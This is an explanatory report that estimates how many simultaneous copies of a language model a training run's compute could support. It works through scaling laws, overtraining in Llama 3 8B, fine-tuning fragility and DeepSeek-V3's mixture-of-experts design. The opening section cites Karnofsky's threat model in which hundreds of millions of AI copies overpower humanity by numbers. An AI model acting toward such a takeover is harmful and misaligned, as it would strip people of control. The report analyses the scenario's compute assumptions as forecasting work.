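# How overtraining, distillation, quantization and sparse models change the number of AI copies a training run can support

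## How many copies a training run can support

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, once, on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The same chips can then run many copies of the finished model at once. *Train once, deploy many* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running copy needs a few dozen. Forecasts of fast AI progress often start from this difference, because it implies that the first AI able to do a person's work would be available in enough copies to form a workforce as soon as it was trained.

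Models handle text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers used to predict the next token from the text so far. During training, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. Engineers measure training and inference in FLOP, arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, and rate hardware by the FLOP it performs per second. "Compute" means an amount of this arithmetic or the hardware that does it.

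### Two estimates of the population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the number of copies at several hundred million in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. His framework came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. In a footnote, he assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first such system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. He compared this to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

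Both of Karnofsky's inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. His running cost is a tenth of hers, and his training run is about ten times the size she expected to be affordable in 2036, the year he assumed. He wrote that her central figures would give even more copies, but at a later date.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a less exact estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Under his definition of "powerful AI", a developer can repurpose the resources that trained the model to run "millions of instances" of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027 but shows no calculation. Elsewhere in the essay he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. One million instances at 10 to 100 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million at human speed,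 which brings Amodei's estimate much closer to Karnofsky's than the word "millions" suggests.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. Anyone can use published figures to estimate this number for today's language models.

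### From training compute to copies

To process one token, a trained model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives this count for the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. The count applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

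Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. The model first makes a prediction with a forward pass, which takes 2N FLOP, as in inference. A backward pass then calculates how the error in the prediction depends on each parameter and on the intermediate values that flow between the model's layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, according to an appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. So training takes 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Researchers still use both constants. For example, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N for each token a model generates and 6N for each token it learns from.

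Now divide the training bill by the cost of running one token:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model could run it on three times as many tokens as it trained on. That number of tokens depends only on the amount of training text, not on the model's size, because a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute both to train on the same text and to run.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes, for example, how the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and each token of inference takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The compute used for training would therefore be enough for Chinchilla to process about 4.2 trillion tokens.

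To convert tokens into copies, this report counts a copy as one session of a model running without pause at 10 output tokens a second. That is close to the human speed in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), which assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is a little over 8 tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second, a copy produces 864,000 tokens a day (3.6 of Epoch AI's working days) and about 315 million a year. Chinchilla's 4.2 trillion tokens would thus keep about 13,000 copies running for a year. This count is calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' published numbers and does not appear in their paper.

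Ten tokens a second is only a rough measure of human thinking speed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, uses the same 380 words a minute in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), but notes that it describes "elliptic" thought, the flashes of words in which people think. Spelled out in full sentences, the same thoughts would run to about 4,200 words a minute. At that rate, a human-speed copy would need eleven times as many tokens, and the training run would support about an eleventh as many copies. A model's token and a token of human thought are also not equally useful on every task. The ten-token figure is useful mainly because it stays fixed from one model to the next.

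A copy in this sense is also a session, not a separate installation. One set of chips holds the parameters and processes many sessions at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users.

Strictly, the number of copies a training run can support is the number that could run for as long as the training lasted, and few training runs last a year. The compute that would run 13,000 copies for a year could run about 53,000 for three months. Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers to keep training runs under about nine months, so a count based on a year will usually understate the number of copies that could run at once by a quarter or more. A year is still the easier basis for comparing models, because developers often don't publish how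 long training took.

### The Chinchilla rule and the square root

Karnofsky's 300 million copies are more than 20,000 times Chinchilla's 13,000, but his imagined training run is also 1.7 million times as large. A bigger training budget adds copies only to the extent that developers use it to train on more text rather than to train a larger model.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra training compute on making the model larger. By their estimate, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. A run that followed this advice with 100 times the compute would support only about 3.5 times as many copies. Developers largely did this, and by 2021 they were training models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

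Hoffmann and colleagues tested again how best to divide compute between model size and training text, using over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In the first of three methods, they trained each size of model for several different lengths and picked the run with the lowest loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) at each level of compute. In the second, they held compute fixed at nine levels and varied the model size, which gave a valley-shaped loss curve at each level with the best size at the bottom. In the third, they fitted a formula in which the loss equals a floor that no model can beat, plus a penalty that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the text grows. All three methods found that model size and tokens should grow at nearly equal rates as compute increases, with exponents of 0.46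 to 0.50 for size and 0.50 to 0.54 for tokens. They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the earlier study's fixed-length training schedule, which had made short runs look worse than they needed to.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single comparison at large scale, but the gap is wide.

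The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. The rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who expect heavy use have good reason to depart from it.

Training compute is 6ND, which equals 0.3D² under the rule D = 20N. So D, and therefore 3D, grows with the square root of training compute. A run with 100 times the compute trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. If it takes the same length of time, it needs 100 times the hardware. Each copy takes ten times as much compute to run, so that hardware can run ten times as many copies.

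GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which considers runs of 10²⁸ FLOP or more possible by 2030. A dense model that followed the rule would support about 78,000 copies for a year at the smaller budget and 1.7 million at the larger, or 22 times as many copies for 500 times the compute. GPT-4's design is not public, so the 78,000 figure is for a dense model with that training budget, not for GPT-4 itself. If the larger run took three months, the developer could run about 7 million copies at once. That is consistent with Amodei's "millions", but not at the speeds he describes, since two million instances at ten times human speed would need the compute of 20 million copies.

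Steinhardt reached a similar number in 2023 by scaling up from GPT-3. He calls the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run the model the "training overhang", which he says is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. GPT-3's training compute could generate 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, three times the 300 billion it trained on, or about 3,400 years of thought at human speed. Steinhardt assumed a 10²⁸ FLOP run in 2030 and multiplied GPT-3's figure by 180, the square root of the increase in training compute, and by 4 because GPT-3 was too large for its training compute. He then reduced the result to account for an expected shortage of text. His central forecast was 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

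Steinhardt also thought Karnofsky's figure was high, and would have put it nearer 18 million than 100 million. The 3D formula gives a similar result. A compute-optimal run of 10³⁰ FLOP supports about 17 million copies for a year, about 18 times fewer than Karnofsky's inputs give. The whole gap comes from the compute needed to run each copy. A dense model that followed the Chinchilla rule at that budget would have about 90 trillion parameters and would need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce 10 tokens a second, whereas Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴. His population therefore requires a model that takes much less compute to run than the Chinchilla rule would produce.

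Since 2023 developers have used several methods to build models that need less computation or memory per copy. They train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, or on the outputs of larger models. Some build large models that use only part of their parameters for each token, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. Developers also store a model's parameters in fewer bits.

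### Copies per training run and copies per unit of compute

A model that takes less compute to run does not always allow more copies per training run. Copies per unit of compute is a separate measure of how many copies of a model of given quality can run on a fixed amount of hardware. The models from the Chinchilla comparison, with GPT-3 added, show how much the two measures can differ. The last column assumes hardware that actually delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

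| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Copies for a year on the training compute | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2,900 | 180,000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 13,300 | 710,000 |

GPT-3 and Gopher trained on the same amount of text, so their training runs support the same number of copies. But Gopher is 60 percent larger, so a given data centre holds correspondingly fewer copies of it. Chinchilla allows more copies than either by both measures, and it is also the better model.

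Suppose a new design halves the arithmetic per token in both training and inference, with no loss of quality. The same data centre can now run twice as many copies. But the training run also needs half as much compute, so the compute used for training can still run only 3D copies, the same number as before. Using only part of a large model for each token works roughly like this.

The number of copies per training run matters for estimating how many copies a developer could launch with the compute used to train a new model, and so for claims like Karnofsky's. Estimating how many AI workers a company or the whole world could run on the chips it has requires the number of copies per unit of compute instead. Epoch AI's counts of digital workers and agents start from hardware in this way.

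### What the formula leaves out

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and the share of it they reach, called utilization, tends to be lower in inference than in training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training, the first pass over text. It assumes 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because this consists largely of inference. If inference in general runs at 12.5 percent and pre-training at 25 percent, the midpoints of those ranges, the same chips over the same time deliver half the tokens that 3D implies, which reduces Chinchilla's 13,000 copies to about 6,700.

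Much of the loss comes from fetching data from memory. A model writes its output one token at a time, and at each step the chips must fetch the parameters and a stored record of every session's text so far. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI fitted its model of Kimi inference to 111 measured runs and found that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed.

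Long inputs reduce the number of copies further. By the same calculation, Nvidia's current generation of chips worldwide could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, output falls 40-fold, to 500 million tokens a second. Part of the reason is that 3D counts tokens read as well as tokens written. A copy that reads eight new tokens for every one it writes uses nine times the compute per token written, which would cut Chinchilla's 13,000 copies to about 1,500. Kaplan and colleagues also dropped a term that grows with context length. For a model of Chinchilla's shape, this term adds about 1 percent to the compute per token at the 1,024-token length they mostly studied, but would more than double it at 128,000 tokens. A training run's compute can therefore support considerably fewer agents working through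 long documents or large programs than the formula suggests.

Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, has the opposite effect because 6ND does not count it. It used to take little compute, but Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift towards reinforcement learning after years in which developers mostly scaled up pre-training. Each token of reinforcement learning takes 8N operations according to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), with 2N to generate the token and 6N to learn from it. That is the compute needed to run four tokens, while a token of pre-training takes as much as running three. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass through a reference model, which raises the reinforcement-learning figure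 to five. A reinforcement-learning stage that used as much compute as pre-training would double the copies per training run, but it would not change how many copies a given data centre can hold, because the model would stay the same size.

Reinforcement learning can change how much each copy gets done, because it has taught models to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord points out that a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task can take on only 1 percent as many tasks at once. If each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, there are as many copies as before, but each takes 100 times longer to finish a task.

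A developer could also run copies on the chips it uses for research outside the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs make up a minority of research spending, with the rest going to experiments and other work. Steinhardt treats the number of copies estimated from training compute as a lower bound because the developer can buy more compute afterwards. But low utilization and long inputs reduce the number, so it is safer to treat 3D as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a lower bound.

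## Llama 3 8B: a small model trained on far more text

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, is roughly as good as Chinchilla at about a ninth of the size. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepMind trained Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. The Chinchilla rule recommends only 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers call training well past that point overtraining, and Meta did it deliberately. Meta reports that the smaller Llama 3 models perform better than compute-optimal models that need the same amount of computation to run.

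By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B needed 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 22 percent more than Chinchilla. But each of its tokens takes only 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to run, against 1.4 × 10¹¹ for Chinchilla.

Both teams published scores on four of the same tests:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 49.5% | 51.3% |
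| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.7% | 74.9% |

Meta measured the Llama scores on the July 2024 update, Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training. Sampling error on the last three tests is about two points in either direction. On RACE, a reading test, Llama 3 8B scored 54 percent and Chinchilla at least 82. But Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored only 58, so the two teams probably posed the questions differently.

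Some test questions also appeared in the training text. Meta found overlaps for 55 percent of PIQA questions and estimated that they raised the 8B model's score by 8.5 points. On MMLU, Meta's method flagged so many questions that it could not estimate the effect. Llama 3 8B may therefore be somewhat worse than Chinchilla, but the two are close.

The compute used to train Llama 3 8B could run it on 45 trillion tokens, three times its training text, compared with 4.2 trillion for Chinchilla. That is enough to run 143,000 copies for a year instead of 13,300, or 10.7 times as many. A factor of 8.75 comes from using less compute per token, and a factor of 1.22 from using more compute in training. The same hardware could therefore run only 8.75 times as many copies of Llama 3 8B as of Chinchilla.

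| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | Copies for a year on the training compute | Copies on 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% | 13,300 | 710,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.7% | 143,000 | 6.3 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 79.3% | 143,000 | 710,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 85.2% | 148,000 | 120,000 |

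As with GPT-3 and Gopher, the number of copies a training run can support barely differs among the three Llama 3 models, but a given data centre can run about 50 times as many copies of the smallest as of the largest. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Chinchilla, so the same hardware can run equal numbers of both. Its extra and better training text raised its MMLU score 12 points above Chinchilla's, rather than allowing a smaller model to match Chinchilla's score.

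How fast a model runs depends on more than its parameter count. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times in how long they take to respond, depending on their shape. Llama 3 8B's advantage over Chinchilla is also larger in memory than in arithmetic. Chinchilla's published design implies that it stores about 1.3 million numbers for every token in a session (80 layers, each with 64 "heads" that keep two sets of 128 numbers). Llama 3 8B stores about 66,000, a twentieth as many, because it has 32 layers and its heads share records in groups. Memory often limits the speed of inference, so the gain on real servers may be larger than the factor of 8.75.

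### Why text can make up for parameters

The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their test models explains the trade:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of ordinary text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. For the exponents, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses α = 0.336 and β = 0.283, which match the original results better than the rounded figures Hoffmann and colleagues printed.

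Because the size and text penalties are added together, a developer can accept a larger size penalty in return for a smaller text penalty. The formula gives Chinchilla a size penalty of 0.092 and a text penalty of 0.150, for a total of 0.242. Llama 3 8B's smaller size about doubles the size penalty, to 0.191, while its extra training text about halves the text penalty, to 0.077, for a total of 0.268.

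Training on more text brings diminishing returns because halving the text penalty takes about 12 times as much text, and each halving removes less than the one before. The size penalty does not change. The next table applies the formula to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on increasing amounts of text. For each amount, it gives the size of the model that would reach the same loss when trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

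| Training tokens for the 8-billion model | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Equally good model at 20 tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 2.16 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 1.5 trillion | 190 | 2.03 | 23 billion | 1.1 |
| 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1.96 | 50 billion | 2.4 |
| 150 trillion | 19,000 | 1.92 | 82 billion | 9 |

Trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the small model matches one nearly three times its size and takes about 10 percent more compute to train than that larger model. Trained on 150 trillion, it matches one ten times its size but takes nine times as much compute to train. Even with unlimited text, it would be no better than a model of about 150 billion parameters trained by the Chinchilla rule.

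### Lifetime cost

Sardana and colleagues, at the company Databricks, worked out how much overtraining pays for itself. Where Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss, they fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over a model's lifetime:

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

Training and inference use equal compute once a model in use has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on (3D), the same quantity that determines copies per training run. Heavier use favours a smaller model, which needs more training text to reach the same loss. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so the paper solves it numerically. It assumes that developers can predict demand before training and that demand depends only on a model's quality.

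*How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times as much text instead reduces lifetime compute by 17 percent. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent.

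Small models are more attractive when developers count the cost of hardware time as well as arithmetic. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts, but only 1 percent when writing output one token at a time. A typical request in their data had 70 tokens of input and 215 of output. On these assumptions, they concluded that developers expecting about a billion requests should train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For 1.5 billion requests, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 3.35 trillion tokens matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and costs 17 percent less overall.

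With 17.5 billion requests, the cheapest model of that quality has 8.6 billion parameters and trains on 12.1 trillion tokens, close to what Meta chose for Llama 3 8B. Its estimated lifetime cost is $4.5 million, compared with $10.8 million for the 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model trains on 1.56 trillion tokens, about 50 per parameter, because the formula's optimum at that size is above the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The savings depend heavily on assuming 1 percent utilization, much lower than Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, which is also mostly inference.

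Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly tested models at up to about 100 tokens per parameter. To test the formula beyond that, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, using each piece of text only once. Loss and the error rate on a broad set of benchmarks fell throughout that range. An earlier analysis had suggested that a model smaller than about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size cannot catch up with a compute-optimal one, however much text it is trained on. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of such a limit, but they trained only their smallest model on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 500 and the 6-billion-parameter model on only 20, so their experiments did not cover an 8-billion-parameter model at 1,900 tokens per parameter.

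Extra text also helped less than the formula predicts. When they refitted the formula to their own results, including longer runs made the curves flatter. They concluded that fits based on ordinary ratios overestimate how much additional text helps at extreme ratios.

### How much came from better data

The formula can help separate the effect of more text from that of better text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, it predicts that Llama 3 8B should match a 50-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule. With the values that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs, the prediction falls to about 30 billion parameters. In practice, Llama 3 8B comes close to a 70-billion-parameter model, so the amount of text seems to explain a good part of the match, with better data and methods explaining the rest. This split is rough because Sardana and colleagues' values come from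 models of 6 billion parameters or fewer.

Meta credits Llama 3's improvement over its earlier models mainly to the quality and diversity of its data and the larger scale of training, but does not measure the two separately. It removed duplicate pages and lines, used classifiers to select high-quality text, and trained on about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent languages other than English. Ending training on small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics raised the 8B model's score on grade-school maths problems by 24 percent, but made almost no difference to the 405B model. Llama 3's new vocabulary also increased the average English token from 3.17 characters in Llama 2 to 3.94, so each token holds about a quarter more text.

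Overtraining therefore explains only part of the 10.7-fold gain in copies per training run. With Meta's data and methods, even a compute-optimal model would probably have needed fewer than 70 billion parameters to match Chinchilla.

### How far developers go

Sardana and colleagues first published their analysis in December 2023, and the number of training tokens per parameter in Meta's models rose quickly around that time. Meta trained its largest Llama 1 model on about 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 2 70B on almost 30 and Llama 3 70B on over 200. The smaller models had higher ratios because Meta trained all the models in a generation on similar amounts of text. Llama 2 7B had 13 times the Chinchilla amount for its size, and Llama 3 8B had more than 90 times.

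Llama 3 8B is typical of small models, because other developers also trained theirs on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The research model OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that almost all recent models of about 7 billion parameters were trained on more than the Chinchilla amount. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025, developers who wanted models that are cheap to run used about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

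The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters may also have risen. From its experiments, Meta estimated that the best use of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. However, that estimate extrapolates from runs nearly 4,000 times smaller.

### A hundred times the training for a tenth of the running cost

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied how far a developer could take this trade. They estimated that 100 times Chinchilla's training compute could produce an equally good model that takes a tenth as much compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later repeated their rule of thumb that each technique for making this kind of trade can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold by using more of the other.

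The same trade raises the two measures of copies by very different amounts. Training uses 100 times as much compute and each copy needs a tenth as much, so the training compute could run 1,000 times as many copies. For Chinchilla, that is 13 million copies for a year instead of 13,300. On hardware that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the number rises only tenfold, from 710,000 to 7.1 million.

Most of the thousandfold increase comes from the larger compute budget. A developer that can use 100 times as much compute in the same time has 100 times the hardware, which could run 100 times as many copies of the original Chinchilla. Overtraining supplies the remaining factor of ten. Forecasters who multiply today's number of AI workers by 1,000 because of overtraining would overstate the gain 100-fold unless the hardware also grows.

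Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: A replication attempt* notes that Villalobos and Atkinson used Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values. With the formula and exponents above, the training compute needed to match Chinchilla rises steeply as the model shrinks. A model a tenth of Chinchilla's size would need about 120 trillion tokens, which would take nine times Chinchilla's training compute. A model a fourteenth of the size would need about 120 times the compute. A model with fewer than about 4 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of text.

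Sardana and colleagues' refitted values are less favourable. With those, even a 7-billion-parameter model could never match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate falls between the two results, so it is best treated as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Their 100-for-10 trade would also take 1.4 quadrillion tokens, over 90 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

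### The supply of text

Web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite. Under the Chinchilla rule, a fourfold increase in compute requires twice as much text, and overtraining requires even more.

In estimating that 300 million copies could run, Karnofsky assumed enough computing power per copy for a dense model with 5 trillion parameters to produce 10 tokens a second. Using his whole training budget to pre-train that model would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, 2,200 times Llama 3's training text. That is 6,700 tokens per parameter, which is within the range that Sardana and colleagues tested on their smallest model, but no developer has that much text.

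Developers can train on the same text several times, and the 3D formula counts each pass as new tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate what repetition is worth. The value of each extra pass decays exponentially, so total effective text approaches a ceiling:

effective text = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant for how quickly repeated text loses its value. If R\* were 10, for example, no number of passes could make the text worth more than 11 times as much unique text.

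Kim and colleagues at Stanford University found that repetition can also do harm. They trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text, over and over. With standard settings, loss fell at first and then rose as the models began to memorise the text, which the formula above does not allow for. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models improved steadily with size only when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters close to zero, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Their best settings used 8 to 16 passes over the text. Their approach to scarce text also relies on larger models or groups of models, which take more compute to run, so it reduces the savings from overtraining.

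Repetition may harm small models much less. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the harm from repeating text instead of using fresh text, at equal compute, depends only on the number of repeats times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. For a second pass over the training text, this ratio is about 0.0005 for Llama 3 8B and 0.05 for Chinchilla. Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models reached 1.5 on their first repeat, thousands of times the value for Llama 3 8B. If the relationship holds at this scale, a developer could train an 8-billion-parameter model on Llama 3's text many times and do almost as well as with fresh text, though the diminishing returns in the loss formula would still apply.

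Repeating the training text would not be enough to support the number of copies in Karnofsky's case. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, one repeat of Llama 3's text gives 0.33, and reaching 33 quadrillion tokens would take over 2,000 repeats. Supporting that many copies would require other ways to reduce the compute each copy uses, or a training run that uses much of its compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates most of its own text.

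### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extra pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse, which they call "catastrophic overtraining".

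The experiments used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published versions saved at different points in training. Each version was fine-tuned on the same data, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) that worked best for it. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more text. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations from Anthropic, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on a test of following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version did about as well as the one trained on only 1.5 trillion.

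The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,900 is a little below that. Two 7-billion-parameter models in the same study had much lower ratios, and OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. It isn't clear from these results whether tokens per parameter determine when the decline starts.

The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run, so changes in the learning rate during that run could also have caused the decline. Springer and colleagues ruled this out by training their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise to the finished parameters, models with more training lost more of their ability to predict text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models with a fixed learning rate. Beyond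 some point, the added fragility outweighed the benefit of more training. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage but often left the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to longer training making a model's loss more sensitive to small changes in its parameters, so that the model learns new things more readily and forgets old ones more easily. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests two ways to reduce the problem on saved versions of OLMo-1B, using two sets of instruction data. One gradually shifts training from ordinary text to the instruction examples, and the other mixes some of the original text into fine-tuning throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning reproduced the original result, in which performance declines with longer pre-training, and both methods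 made the decline smaller.

The decline that Springer and colleagues found is only a few percent, and better fine-tuning seems to reduce it. But it shows a weakness in counting copies by training tokens, because 3D increases with every additional token even if the extra training makes the finished model worse. Training OLMo-1B on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion adds 30 percent to the number of copies its training compute could run, but after ordinary fine-tuning each copy would do slightly worse work.

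## DeepSeek-V3: using part of a large model for each token

Llama 3 8B takes little computation per token because the whole model is small. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, takes little for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, or a sparse model, and call the 37 billion its active parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

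### How the router chooses experts

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention combines a token with information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and in 58 of them DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, but only eight of the other 256 process any given token.

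A small component called the router picks the eight. The model represents the token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and the router has a list of the same length for each of the 256 experts. For each expert, the router multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A simple function turns each total into a score between 0 and 1. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores to add up to 1. The eight experts and the shared one then process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each of the eight by its rescaled score. The model repeats this for every token in each of the 58 layers.

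*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* counts the parameters layer by layer, and its figures show where the idle ones are.

Each expert has 44 million parameters in this 2025 count, so a layer's 257 experts hold 11.3 billion. The nine that process a token hold 396 million, the same number as the ordinary feed-forward network in each of the model's first three layers. A layer with experts therefore does about as much arithmetic as one of those first three layers but stores 29 times as many feed-forward parameters. Attention adds 187 million parameters per layer, all of which are used for every token. Across the whole model, each token uses about 5.5 percent of the parameters.

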